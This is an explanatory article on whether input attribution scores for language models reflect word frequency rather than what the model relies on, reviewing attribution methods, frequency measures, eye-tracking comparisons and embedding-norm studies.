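# Do input attribution scores follow word frequency rather than what a language model relies on?

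## Attribution scores, word frequency and three ways they can be linked

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Input attribution methods explain a particular output by giving each input token a number, called its attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use these scores to trace wrong answers, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as an applicant's name.

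Attribution scores are often higher for rare and surprising words than for common ones. But a word's rarity is a property of the language, and anyone can measure it without running the model. So when an auditor takes a high score as evidence about the model, the score may only reflect how rare the word is in English.

In an invented example, a model reads "The lobster bisque at the hotel was not good. Was the guest satisfied?" and answers "No". An auditor runs an attribution method on that answer, and "bisque" gets the highest score, ahead of "not" and "good". The model may have relied on "bisque" to reach its answer. But "bisque" is also the rarest word in the prompt, and it might have received the highest score whatever the model was doing.

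### What the scores measure

Every attribution method explains a number. For the answer "No", this is usually the token's logit, the raw score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. Here $f(x)$ is that logit and $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input.

The cheapest score is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the logit changes when someone nudges the token's embedding:

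$$s_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2$$

Attribution scores computed from a gradient are called saliency. In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) hid each word of a sentence in turn from BERT, an early language model. Each time, they computed the norm of the gradient of the hidden word's logit with respect to each token, then added up the norms for each token. The totals correlated with word frequency, though they concern guessing words in general rather than any particular answer. A gradient is also only local, so a token that matters a great deal can still score near zero if the logit has levelled off.

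Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, which gives the score a sign:

$$g_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Integrated gradients (IG) repairs the problem of levelling off. It adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

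The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a zero baseline and a single step at the real input, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It deletes the token and records the difference:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

*AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, applies this to a classifier of written narratives and takes scores near zero to mark tokens that the prediction did not depend on. But a token the model relies on can also score near zero if another part of the input is enough to produce the same prediction. If "The guest complained" were added to the restaurant prompt, the model might still answer "No" after either that sentence or the word "not" was deleted, so both would score near zero.

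Shapley values deal with such redundancy by averaging over every set $S$ of other tokens that could be present. With $d$ tokens in all, and $v(S)$ for the output when only $S$ is present:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Nine words already mean 512 subsets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. LIME samples instead. It masks random groups of tokens and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, with $z_j = 1$ where token $j$ stays in:

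$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j\Big)^2$$

The usual version adds a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. Without this penalty, and with one particular choice of the weights $\pi$, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Attention weights are a different sort of quantity. In each layer, the model mixes information from token $j$ into position $i$ in proportion to

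$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are vectors of length $m$ that the layer computes from its tokens. The output appears nowhere in this formula. Earlier experiments, which Hollenstein and Beinborn cite, found that quite different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction.

How far apart can these scores be on one and the same model? Sarpong and Commey work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), and the example fits the restaurant review if $x_1$ stands for the presence of "not" and $x_2$ for the presence of "good", with a negative verdict only when both are there. Gradient times input and leave-one-out give each word 1, so the credit adds up to 2 for an output that rose by 1. IG from a zero baseline gives each word ½, and so do Shapley values. Start IG from a baseline in which "not" is already present,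 and "not" gets 0 while "good" gets 1. Nobody has made a mistake here; the formulas measure different things. On real models the spread is wide too: Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings: 1 means identical order, 0 no relation.)

The choice of target also changes the ranking. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, kept the model, the prompts and the method (IG) fixed over 120 questions and changed only the number to explain, from the output token's logit to its probability or log-probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens agreed at only 0.47 to 0.62. The scores also depend on which tokens are allowed to receive one. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir",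 IG for "noir" puts much of its weight on "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only prompt tokens can receive scores, the weight goes to "black". The auditor's finding about "bisque" therefore has no fixed meaning until the auditor specifies the target, the baseline, the tokens that can receive a score and what stays fixed.

### What counts as a rare word

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a reference corpus, which researchers choose. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, for example, uses film and television subtitles (25.4 million words), on blogs, tweets and newspapers, and on children's books. Researchers nearly always take the logarithm of the frequency, because the step from one occurrence to two matters about as much as the step from 100 to 200. A common unit is the Zipf value, the base-10 logarithm of occurrences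 per billion words.

Self-information is minus the logarithm of a word's probability in the corpus, $-\log_2 p(w)$, in bits. This is log frequency with the sign reversed, so correlations with the two measures differ only in sign, and a study that reports both has one finding. Surprisal uses the word's probability given its context, $-\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$. Inverse document frequency (IDF) counts the documents that contain a word instead of its occurrences, and equals $\log_2(N/n)$ for a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ documents. TF-IDF multiplies IDF by the word's count in the given text.

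Suppose the review comes from a small corpus of 1,024 restaurant reviews with a total of 16,384 words. The counts below are invented, and chosen to make the logarithms whole numbers. For surprisal, the context is only the preceding word (or the start of the review), whereas a language model would use all the preceding text.

| Word | Occurrences | Reviews with it | Probability after preceding word | Self-information | Surprisal | IDF | TF-IDF |
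|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,024 | 512 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| lobster | 16 | 16 | 1/256 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| bisque | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 11 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| at | 128 | 128 | 1/8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| the | 1,024 | 512 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| hotel | 64 | 32 | 1/32 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| was | 512 | 512 | 1/4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| not | 64 | 64 | 1/16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| good | 128 | 128 | 1/4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

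Self-information and IDF rank the words in almost the same order (Spearman 0.98). They differ on words like "hotel" and "not", which are equally frequent, because people who write about hotels repeat the word, so its 64 occurrences are in only 32 reviews. TF-IDF ranks "the" above "was" only because "the" occurs twice.

The rank correlation between surprisal and self-information in this sentence is 0.40. It is low because "bisque" is the rarest word in the sentence but is easy to predict, since it follows half of the occurrences of "lobster" in this corpus. The context makes its surprisal 10 bits lower than its self-information. An attribution score that followed rarity would therefore rank "bisque" first, while one that followed surprisal would rank it last. Neither "not" nor "good", the words that settle the question about the guest, ranks first in any of the columns.

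IDF comes from library science. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed treating a search term's specificity as a function of how people use the term rather than what it means. In one of her test collections, the stem "flow-" occurred in 144 of 200 documents, so it hardly helped to tell them apart, however precise its meaning. Her original formula gave a term found in $n$ of $N$ documents the whole-number weight $f(N) - f(n) + 1$, where $f(n)$ is the integer $m$ for which $2^{m-1} < n \le 2^m$. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them weighs 2 and a term found in three weighs 7. Weighting terms this way substantially improved search results in all three collections she tried.

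She thought frequent words mattered too. When she removed the most frequent terms from the queries, the share of relevant documents that a search could find fell by at least 30 per cent, and in one collection it fell from 75 to 25 per cent. She also said that the weight has more to do with how well a term distinguishes documents from each other than with how well it indicates what a document is about.

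Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, warns about treating IDF as an amount of information, since a word would then carry $-\log P$ whether or not it had anything to do with the query. Surprisal is the only column in the table that can depend on the question, and only if the question comes before the review. If the question comes after the review, changing it from "Was the guest satisfied?" to "Where did the guest eat?" leaves every number the same, even though "hotel" now decides the answer and "not" is irrelevant. Attribution scores that keep the same order under both questions would look suspicious for that reason alone.

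All these measures are very unevenly spread over a text. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank. According to MIT Technology Review's *Data mining reveals fundamental pattern of human thinking*, "the" makes up about 7 per cent of English text, and some 135 words account for half of it. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, attributes this to both grammar and meaning. Speakers use the word classes at broadly comparable rates, but the classes differ greatly in size. In a corpus of spoken Dutch, five articles supply 6 of every 100 words and 91,762 nouns supply 13, so the average article occurs more than 8,000 times as often as the average noun. Within a class, words that are too general or too specific are used less; "submarine", for example, fits fewer occasions than "thing".

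Researchers still dispute the origin of Zipf's law. *Zipf Distributions from Two-Stage Symbolic Processes* (2025) derives the same curve without using meaning, from randomly drawn letters with a blank ending each word. This matters for attribution because only an account like Lestrade's gives a reason to expect that rare words tend to be the informative ones.

### Causal reliance

"The model reasoned from the soup" is not something an auditor can check. A narrower claim is: the output changes when "bisque" becomes another plausible word and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. That is causal reliance of this output on this token. As a quantity, it could be the average size of the change over plausible replacements $w'$:

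$$R_j = \mathbb{E}_{w'}\,\big|\,f(x) - f(x_{j \to w'})\,\big|$$

If replacing "bisque" with "stew" or "chowder" barely changes the logit of "No", the model does not rely on that word here, whatever its attribution score. When "bad" replaces "good", a model that uses the sentence's meaning should assign "No" a lower probability or switch to "Yes".

The use of plausible words separates this from leave-one-out and from zero baselines. Deleting "good" leaves "the lobster bisque at the hotel was not", and an all-zero embedding corresponds to no word, so the model may react to the damaged input rather than to the loss of the word's meaning. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. A frequency artefact is the part of an attribution score that follows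 a word's corpus frequency but does not match causal reliance.

The definition covers only the model's input and output, not the computation between them. A model might infer internally that bisque is an expensive dish and then not use that information, and no swap would reveal this. If swapping "not" changes the answer, that doesn't show whether the model handles negation or has memorised "not good" as a phrase. Answering such questions requires ablation inside the network, where a researcher neutralises an internal activation and measures the effect. Single swaps also miss redundant words, as deletions do. The definition also requires someone to decide what counts as plausible.

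### Three explanations of the link

If rare words score higher across many prompts, the link could arise in three ways, which have very different consequences for the auditor.

The attribution method itself may produce the link, and one simple way is through tokenisation. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that current tokenisers keep most of the most common English words whole, but average 0.35 to 0.45 words per token on words sampled at random from a large dictionary. A rare word is thus typically two or three tokens long. Even if the model treats all tokens alike, an auditor who adds up absolute token scores to get word scores will give a rare word two or three times the score of a single-token word.

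Alternatively, the model may have learned to respond to rarity, in which case the scores are right and the model's behaviour needs attention. It is well established that outputs can depend on frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites findings that models do arithmetic better with numbers that were common in their training data, and that they copy rare tokens less reliably although copying is the same task for any token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which rate answers in order to steer the training of chatbots. All ten rated common words higher when the prompt concerned the best thing, and seven did so even when it concerned the worst thing. These models favour common words rather than rare ones, but their output does depend on frequency, and changing the attribution method would not remove that dependence.

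The remaining possibility is that word frequency and attribution scores have a common cause. Rare words are often the informative ones, so a model that uses the informative words will seem to favour rare ones. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. For their strongest model, "masterpiece" had the highest score at 104, compared with 4.9 for "best" and 1.7 for "love". "Masterpiece" makes the reviewer's opinion clear, while "love" is used about many things, including a film's plot.

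Even in this example, "masterpiece" may lead partly because of how Li and colleagues calculated the scores. They averaged each word's score over the test sentences that contain it, so a word that appears in only one or two can get an extreme average by chance more easily than a common word can. They also divided by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the model is confident. Dividing by such a small number greatly inflates some scores.

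A correlation on its own fits all three explanations. They come apart when someone changes the word or the model:

| Explanation | Swap in a commoner synonym | Swap in an equally rare word with no bearing on the answer | Retrain the model on a task that common words decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the method | Score falls, output holds | Score stays high even if the output moves | Rare words still score high |
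| Learned by the model | Score falls and output moves | Score and output both hold | Link fades, as far as the retraining undoes the habit |
| Common cause | Score and output both hold | Score falls and output moves | High scores go to the common words |

The entry about removing the reward models' bias toward common words is qualified because the bias may come from the general language models that developers built them on. If so, retraining on the final task alone might not remove it.

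Mixtures are likely in practice. *TAME* (2026) scores the tokens of fine-tuning data by how much they contribute to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can learn from narrow bad examples. The scores correlated with surprisal at 0.68. In one of the two models tested, rarity accounted for a lot of the scoring but not all of it, because words that convey unwarranted certainty were still overrepresented among the high scores within every band of similar surprisal.

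The synonym test is also harder to run than the table suggests. "Soup" is more common than "bisque" partly because it covers more soups. According to Lestrade, how widely a word applies helps determine how often people use it. A swap that changes the frequency will therefore often change the meaning a little too.

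## How closely scores follow frequency, length and term weights

The fullest measurements of the link between attribution scores and word frequency come from researchers who compare language models with human readers. An eye-tracker records how long a reader's eyes pause on each word, and these pauses are called fixations. Readers look longer at long and rare words and often skip common ones such as "the", so anyone comparing a model's scores with reading times has to check both against word length and frequency.

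### Reading times and BERT

Hollenstein and Beinborn used two English eye-tracking datasets. In GECO, 14 native speakers read Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. In ZuCo, 30 native speakers read single sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. The human score for a word was its share of the time spent on the sentence, averaged over readers. The model's score for a word was its saliency summed over BERT's predictions of each hidden word.

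Averaged over sentences, BERT's saliency correlated with reading time at 0.54 on GECO and 0.68 on ZuCo. The correlations were slightly lower for two lighter versions of BERT and zero for shuffled scores. Attention weights from BERT's last layer correlated at only 0.18 and 0.11. The saliency correlations varied widely across sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 on ZuCo and 0.39 on GECO, so a GECO sentence with no correlation would not be unusual.

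The Spearman correlations with length and frequency were:

| Corpus and score | Length, within sentences | Length, all words pooled | Frequency, within sentences | Frequency, all words pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO, readers | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| GECO, BERT saliency | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| ZuCo, readers | 0.75 | 0.47 | −0.52 | −0.36 |
| ZuCo, BERT saliency | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.65 | −0.40 |

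Within sentences, saliency follows word frequency more closely than reading time does. The within-sentence comparison resembles an audit, in which an auditor ranks the words of a single prompt. But even a correlation of −0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in the ranks unexplained, so a guess at the top-scoring word based on a frequency list could easily be wrong.

Hollenstein and Beinborn calculated the pooled figures by adjusting the scores for sentence length and ranking all the words of a corpus together. Every correlation fell, and pooling itself may be part of the reason. Suppose one sentence has three words with Zipf values of 7, 5 and 3 and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and another has words with Zipf values of 6, 4 and 2 and scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Within each sentence, rarer words score higher, so both correlations are −1. When the six words are pooled, the correlation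 is −0.2, because even the most common word in the first sentence scores higher than the rarest word in the second. In a real corpus, "the" also occurs thousands of times with the same frequency value but different scores.

Pooling also shrinks the gap between BERT and the readers, from 0.12 and 0.13 to 0.03 and 0.04. The finding that BERT follows frequency more closely than people do therefore depends almost entirely on the within-sentence figures.

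Those figures do not show whether a method tracks rarity or only separates content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) from function words (articles, prepositions and the like), because function words are also the most common words in the language. Both BERT and the readers gave content words higher scores than function words, and the contrast was sharper in BERT. In the restaurant review from the previous section, we could give "lobster", "bisque", "hotel" and "good" a score of 1 and the other five words a score of 0. These scores ignore frequency completely, yet their correlation with frequency is −0.70, stronger than BERT's on either corpus.

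### Four languages, and a regression that seems to disagree

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, repeated the comparison in English, Dutch, German and Russian, using a BERT model for each language and a multilingual one. Within sentences, the correlation between saliency and frequency was about −0.85 in German and −0.78 in Russian, and slightly stronger with the multilingual model. For readers, the correlation was −0.78 in German and −0.51 in Russian, so in Russian the model followed frequency far more closely than people did.

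Last-layer attention was again much weaker, but first-layer attention came close to saliency, as did attention flow, which traces attention through all the layers back to the input. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports that the correlation with frequency rank in BERT is only 0.06 for attention weights but 0.75 for the size of the vectors they multiply, so raw weights capture little of the frequency effect.

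The kind of text seems to matter more than the language, so the German results don't show that German models are more sensitive to word rarity. The Dutch and English versions of the Christie novel gave similar results, while the two English corpora differed from each other. The German data were 89 sentences from biology and physics textbooks, where long technical terms appear among ordinary articles and prepositions. Morger and colleagues also added up the scores of word pieces, which by itself gives long German compounds higher scores.

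Their regressions suggest a much weaker relationship. With frequency as the only predictor, $R^2$, the share of variance that a fitted straight line accounts for, ranged from 0.07 on English GECO to 0.31 in German. These values seem hard to reconcile with correlations of −0.8.

The two numbers mostly measure different things. The regressions predict human reading time and use saliency only as another predictor, so none of these $R^2$ values measures how well frequency explains saliency. The regressions also pool the words of all sentences, whereas the correlations are computed within each sentence and then averaged.

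The shape of the relation could also matter. A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise as frequency falls, while $R^2$ measures how closely they follow a straight line. For example, five words with log frequencies of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a rank correlation of −1, but a straight line accounts for only 53 per cent of the variance in scores.

Morger and colleagues suspect that the relation with frequency remains curved even after taking logarithms of everything. For English, pooling looks like the better explanation. Hollenstein and Beinborn's pooled correlations between frequency and reading time were −0.25 and −0.36, which square to 0.06 and 0.13. The $R^2$ values for slightly different selections from the same two corpora are 0.07 and 0.13, so there is hardly anything left for curvature to explain.

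Pooling may also explain why saliency was the worst predictor of reading time in the regressions, worse even than last-layer attention, which had barely correlated with reading time. Each word's reading time is a share of its sentence's total, so the shares get smaller as sentences get longer. Attention weights also add up to 1 and shrink in the same way. When the sentences are pooled, attention may predict reading time partly because both vary with sentence length.

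### Length or frequency?

Long words tend to be rare, so a score that correlates with length will usually correlate with frequency too. Within sentences, saliency correlates more strongly with length than with frequency in both English corpora, although BERT isn't told how many letters a word has. In the pooled figures, the correlation with frequency is slightly stronger.

How much of the frequency link would remain among words of equal length? If $s$ is saliency, $f$ frequency and $l$ length, the partial correlation is

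$$r_{sf\cdot l} = \frac{r_{sf} - r_{sl}\,r_{fl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sl}^2)(1-r_{fl}^2)}}$$

The answer depends heavily on $r_{fl}$, the correlation between frequency and length. If $r_{fl}$ is −0.6, the ZuCo figure weakens from −0.65 to −0.39 and the GECO figure from −0.48 to −0.15. If it is −0.8, the ZuCo figure weakens to −0.18 and the GECO figure becomes slightly positive, at 0.09. The formula is only approximate for averaged rank correlations, but it shows that we can conclude little from the frequency figures without the length figures.

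Morger and colleagues found that, for human readers, adding word frequency to a regression that already included length raised $R^2$ by at most 0.04, and not at all in Russian. They did not run the same regression with saliency as the outcome.

The correlations show that saliency is higher for words that are long, rare and rich in content, three properties that usually occur together in ordinary text. They do not show that BERT relies on length itself. Length could be a proxy for word class or for the number of word pieces. It could also reflect how often a word appeared in BERT's training data more accurately than a frequency list compiled from other texts.

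### Agreement with readers is not faithfulness

An auditor needs attribution scores to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used. Hollenstein and Beinborn suggest that saliency could be a "cognitively more plausible" way to interpret language models because it resembles human reading. This resemblance does not establish faithfulness, because a model may use words that no reader would dwell on. Morger and colleagues state that their comparison does not test faithfulness.

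*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared word frequencies and BERT's attention flow with human reading times. On film-review sentences from ZuCo, word frequencies from the British National Corpus matched reading times better than attention flow did, and only a classic model of eye movements did as well as the frequencies. Importance scores based on these frequencies can be produced without running a language model.

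They then fed the words of a sentence gradually, highest-scoring first, to BERT models they had trained on each task, and recorded how fast the probability of the correct label rose. The best orderings came from two small networks they had trained from scratch, although these networks' scores agreed with readers much less than attention flow did. For sentiment, one of the two networks put more weight on adjectives, while the other methods tended to pick nouns first. Adding words by their corpus probability did worse than adding them at random, as one would expect if the most common words went in first.

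The winning scores were explanations of the small networks but worked best on BERT, so this test seems to measure how well scores find the words the task depends on, whichever model they describe. Another problem is that the sentence fragments it uses are damaged input, as in leave-one-out. The results still show that the scores most like human reading don't necessarily best identify the words needed for a decision.

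### Scores for actual decisions

Hollenstein and Beinborn's totals measure how much each word helps BERT guess other words, not how much it affects a particular decision. In the restaurant review, "bisque" could get a high total because it helps BERT guess "lobster". That total would be the same whether the question was about the guest's satisfaction or where the meal took place.

The link looks weaker when researchers score real decisions. In *Towards Explainability in NLP*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and two related models to classify film reviews and news stories and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, to score the words in 1,000 test examples. Then they compared the top-scoring 30 per cent of words with all words of the same part of speech.

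The high-scoring words often had a lower mean frequency but nearly the same median, which suggests that the top group merely lacked a few extremely common words. The pattern varied between datasets and models, and Dong and colleagues concluded that the relationship is "not certain". Their result fits the suspicion that word class explains much of the link between scores and frequency, but it can't settle the question because they used a different attribution method and counted frequency in the training examples rather than in general English.

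In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020) found that words' average attribution scores varied most among rare words. At least five people read each of 1,821 crime stories, rated how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and highlighted the passages behind their rating. The researchers trained BERT-based models to predict the ratings and applied integrated gradients, averaging over 20 training runs.

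This is weak evidence of a frequency artefact, because averages over few occurrences vary more anyway. If all words drew their scores from the same distribution, the average for a word with four occurrences would vary five times as much as for a word with 100. The human highlights showed the same pattern, and Kreiss and colleagues left words with fewer than 25 occurrences out of that analysis because the proportions for such words tend to be exaggerated. A more informative result came from comparing people with models. The size of a word's attribution score had almost no correlation (0.07) with how often readers highlighted it, although words that readers highlighted more than chance did tend to get higher scores.

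IG scores can be positive or negative, and the rare words in the plot spread out on both sides of zero. A correlation between frequency and signed scores could therefore be close to zero even if rare words had the largest scores in absolute value. Hollenstein and Beinborn's gradient norms are never negative, so their results do not have this problem, and comparing them directly with correlations based on signed scores could mislead.

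People who use attribution scores sometimes link them to word frequency on purpose. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) looks for the words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests, and it divides each word's IG score by the word's frequency in English to push down common words. With the counts from the restaurant corpus, this would multiply the score of "bisque" by 16 relative to "good". Because of this division, an auditor can't learn anything about the model from a correlation between these scores and rarity.

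### Measurements on newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and guesses hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas today's chatbots generate text from left to right. The correlations of −0.48 and −0.65, and the German −0.85, are historical results about gradient norms in one family of small models, and they don't transfer easily to chatbots. Hollenstein and Beinborn warned that the same sum would inflate the scores of early words in a left-to-right model, because later words cannot help to predict earlier ones.

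Evidence on left-to-right models is more indirect. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2 to score the ten words before each word of several spoken stories. Content words contributed more to the next-word predictions than function words, as in BERT. But words at the start and end of the ten-word window also scored higher than those in the middle. A frequency study therefore has to control for position too, since a sentence's first word is often a common one like "the".

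Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged chatbot answers, and compared the recordings with attention in models up to Llama 3.1. The BERT-type models agreed with the readers more than the left-to-right ones did, and Llama 3 and 3.1 agreed less than Llama 2. Reading time correlated with word length at 0.43, so word length may again explain some of the agreement. *TAME* reports a much higher correlation of 0.68, but it is with surprisal and concerns fine-tuning data.

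The most recent test of whether scores follow term weights found very little sign that they do. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) used three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model filled in the missing names in a sentence, such as one about a bridge that crosses a river. Just before the model wrote the second name, a simple linear classifier, called a probe, used the output of the model's attention heads to classify the relation as one of 16, such as "crosses" or "child". The probe was trained on five examples of each relation.

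Each attention head's output is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens, and the probe is linear, so the probe's decision splits exactly into one score per token. Popovič and Färber compared these scores with TF-IDF weights calculated from the examples. The weights are high for tokens typical of one relation and not of the others. If the probe merely relied on telltale words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses", its scores should agree with the weights. Their average Spearman correlation was 0.095 to 0.115. The scores closely matched the TF-IDF weights for the wrong answer in only 5.3 to 7.7 per cent of the probe's errors.

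On the other hand, nearly half of the positive evidence (47.5 to 49.1 per cent) fell on tokens typical of the predicted relation. That share could be well above chance or no higher than chance, depending on how many of a prompt's tokens count as typical. The scores can be positive or negative, so the low correlation could hide a link with their size. Popovič and Färber also point out that the scores explain the probe's decision, not what the language model computed.

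A word's TF-IDF weight for a relation reflects how distinctive the word is of that relation's examples, not how rare it is in English. A fairly common word like "river" can get a high weight because it appears only in the examples for "crosses", while a very rare word that appears in none of the examples gets no weight. The low correlations are therefore evidence that the probe doesn't rely on telltale words, but they don't show whether its scores rise for rare words.

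## How frequency enters through embeddings and attention

A model looks up each token's embedding, rescales it, and mixes it with the vectors of other tokens through attention. It repeats the mixing over many layers until it produces a logit. Gradient scores are computed by working backwards from the logit through the same steps. Word frequency can affect each step, because training updates the embeddings of common tokens far more often than those of rare ones.

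### Embedding length and information gain

The simplest mark that frequency leaves on an embedding is its length, or norm. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier research in which common tokens had shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) explains why this happens in skip-gram, an older model that learns one vector per word by learning to distinguish the word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words.

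Their explanation relies on a word's information gain, which is how far seeing the word shifts the distribution of the words around it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w' \mid w)}{p(w')}$$

"The" appears next to almost any word, so its information gain in a corpus of 17 million words was only 0.04, compared with 10.24 for "Stenella", a genus of dolphins.

After perfect training, skip-gram's vectors satisfy

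$$p(w' \mid w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{u_w \cdot v_{w'}}$$

where $u_w$ is the embedding of $w$, $v_{w'}$ is a second vector that represents $w'$ as a neighbour, $q$ is the distribution of the random words, and $\nu$ is the number of random words per real neighbour. A word whose neighbours look like the corpus as a whole has an embedding close to a reference point, which the average embedding $\bar u$ approximates. The more unusual the neighbours, the farther from this point the embedding has to be. For small shifts, KL divergence behaves like half a squared distance, so

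$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (u_w - \bar u)^\top G\,(u_w - \bar u)$$

where $G$ is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors. Strictly speaking, the result applies to embeddings after centring and rescaling. But the raw squared norm also followed information gain closely: a straight line accounted for 83 per cent of the variance among words with more than 1,000 occurrences.

Part of the information gain measured for rarer words is noise. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 equally common words, and another word occurs once, surrounded by ten different neighbours. Each neighbour then has an observed probability of 1/10 instead of 1/1,000. This gives an information gain of log 100, or 4.6, even if the neighbours are there by chance.

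Oyama and colleagues estimated this noise by shuffling the corpus ten times. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its real associations, so any remaining information gain is error, and they subtracted it. Retraining the embeddings on shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so they corrected the norms by grouping words of similar frequency and subtracting the value at each group's third percentile.

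The correction made the squared norm a better measure of informativeness. The chance that a random proper noun scored higher than a random verb rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Another test used the norm to guess which word of a pair, such as "cat" and "munchkin" (a breed of cat), is more general. The correction raised accuracy from 25 to 62 per cent when the general word was the rarer of the two, but lowered it from 94 to 76 per cent when the general word was more common, because frequency had accounted for part of the raw norm's accuracy on those pairs.

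So a long skip-gram embedding can mean that a word is informative or only that it is rare. The theory also assumes that training has converged. Gong, He and colleagues (2018) found in *FRAGE* that the embeddings of common words moved twice as far during training as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin, where they had started. A rare word can therefore also have a short embedding because training has barely changed it.

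### Tied and untied embeddings

A language model has an input table for reading tokens and an output table for predicting them. A tied model uses one table for both. Oyama and colleagues extended their theory to language models and found that it held approximately for models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. In language models, though, the theory applies to the vector that the last layer passes to the output table. That vector already mixes information from the whole context. The derivation doesn't cover the input embeddings, which attribution methods score.

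Input embeddings show a less consistent relationship between length and frequency. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted embedding length against token frequency for versions of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, with tied and untied input and output embeddings. After 10,000 training steps, the untied input embeddings all had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0, regardless of frequency. In the tied table and the untied output table, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. Over most of the frequency range, more common tokens had longer embeddings in those two tables, the reverse of the skip-gram result.

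The difference comes from how the tables are trained. The model scores every token in the vocabulary for each prediction, so every row of the output table receives a gradient at every step, but a row of the input table receives one only when its token appears in the text. In the tied model, about 70 per cent of the early gradient signal came from the output side, so the shared table grew to resemble an output table.

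These are single runs on different versions of the same dataset, and 10,000 steps is early in training. The untied input embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values, so their lengths might still come to depend on frequency. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE* that average embedding length rose steadily from the rarest tokens to the most common in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters. The gap widened during training, as the embeddings of rare tokens shrank and those of common tokens grew.

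One cause of such shrinkage is weight decay, a routine step that makes weights slightly smaller at each update. If a token never appears in the training text, its untied input embedding receives no gradient to offset the decay. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 public model repositories. In 67 of the 190 untied models, but none of the 101 tied ones, some usable tokens had embeddings with lengths below one millionth, including Telugu word pieces and chat tags. Developers may not notice the effect of weight decay on rare tokens. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), stronger weight decay made predictions of rare tokens worse but hardly changed the average training loss.

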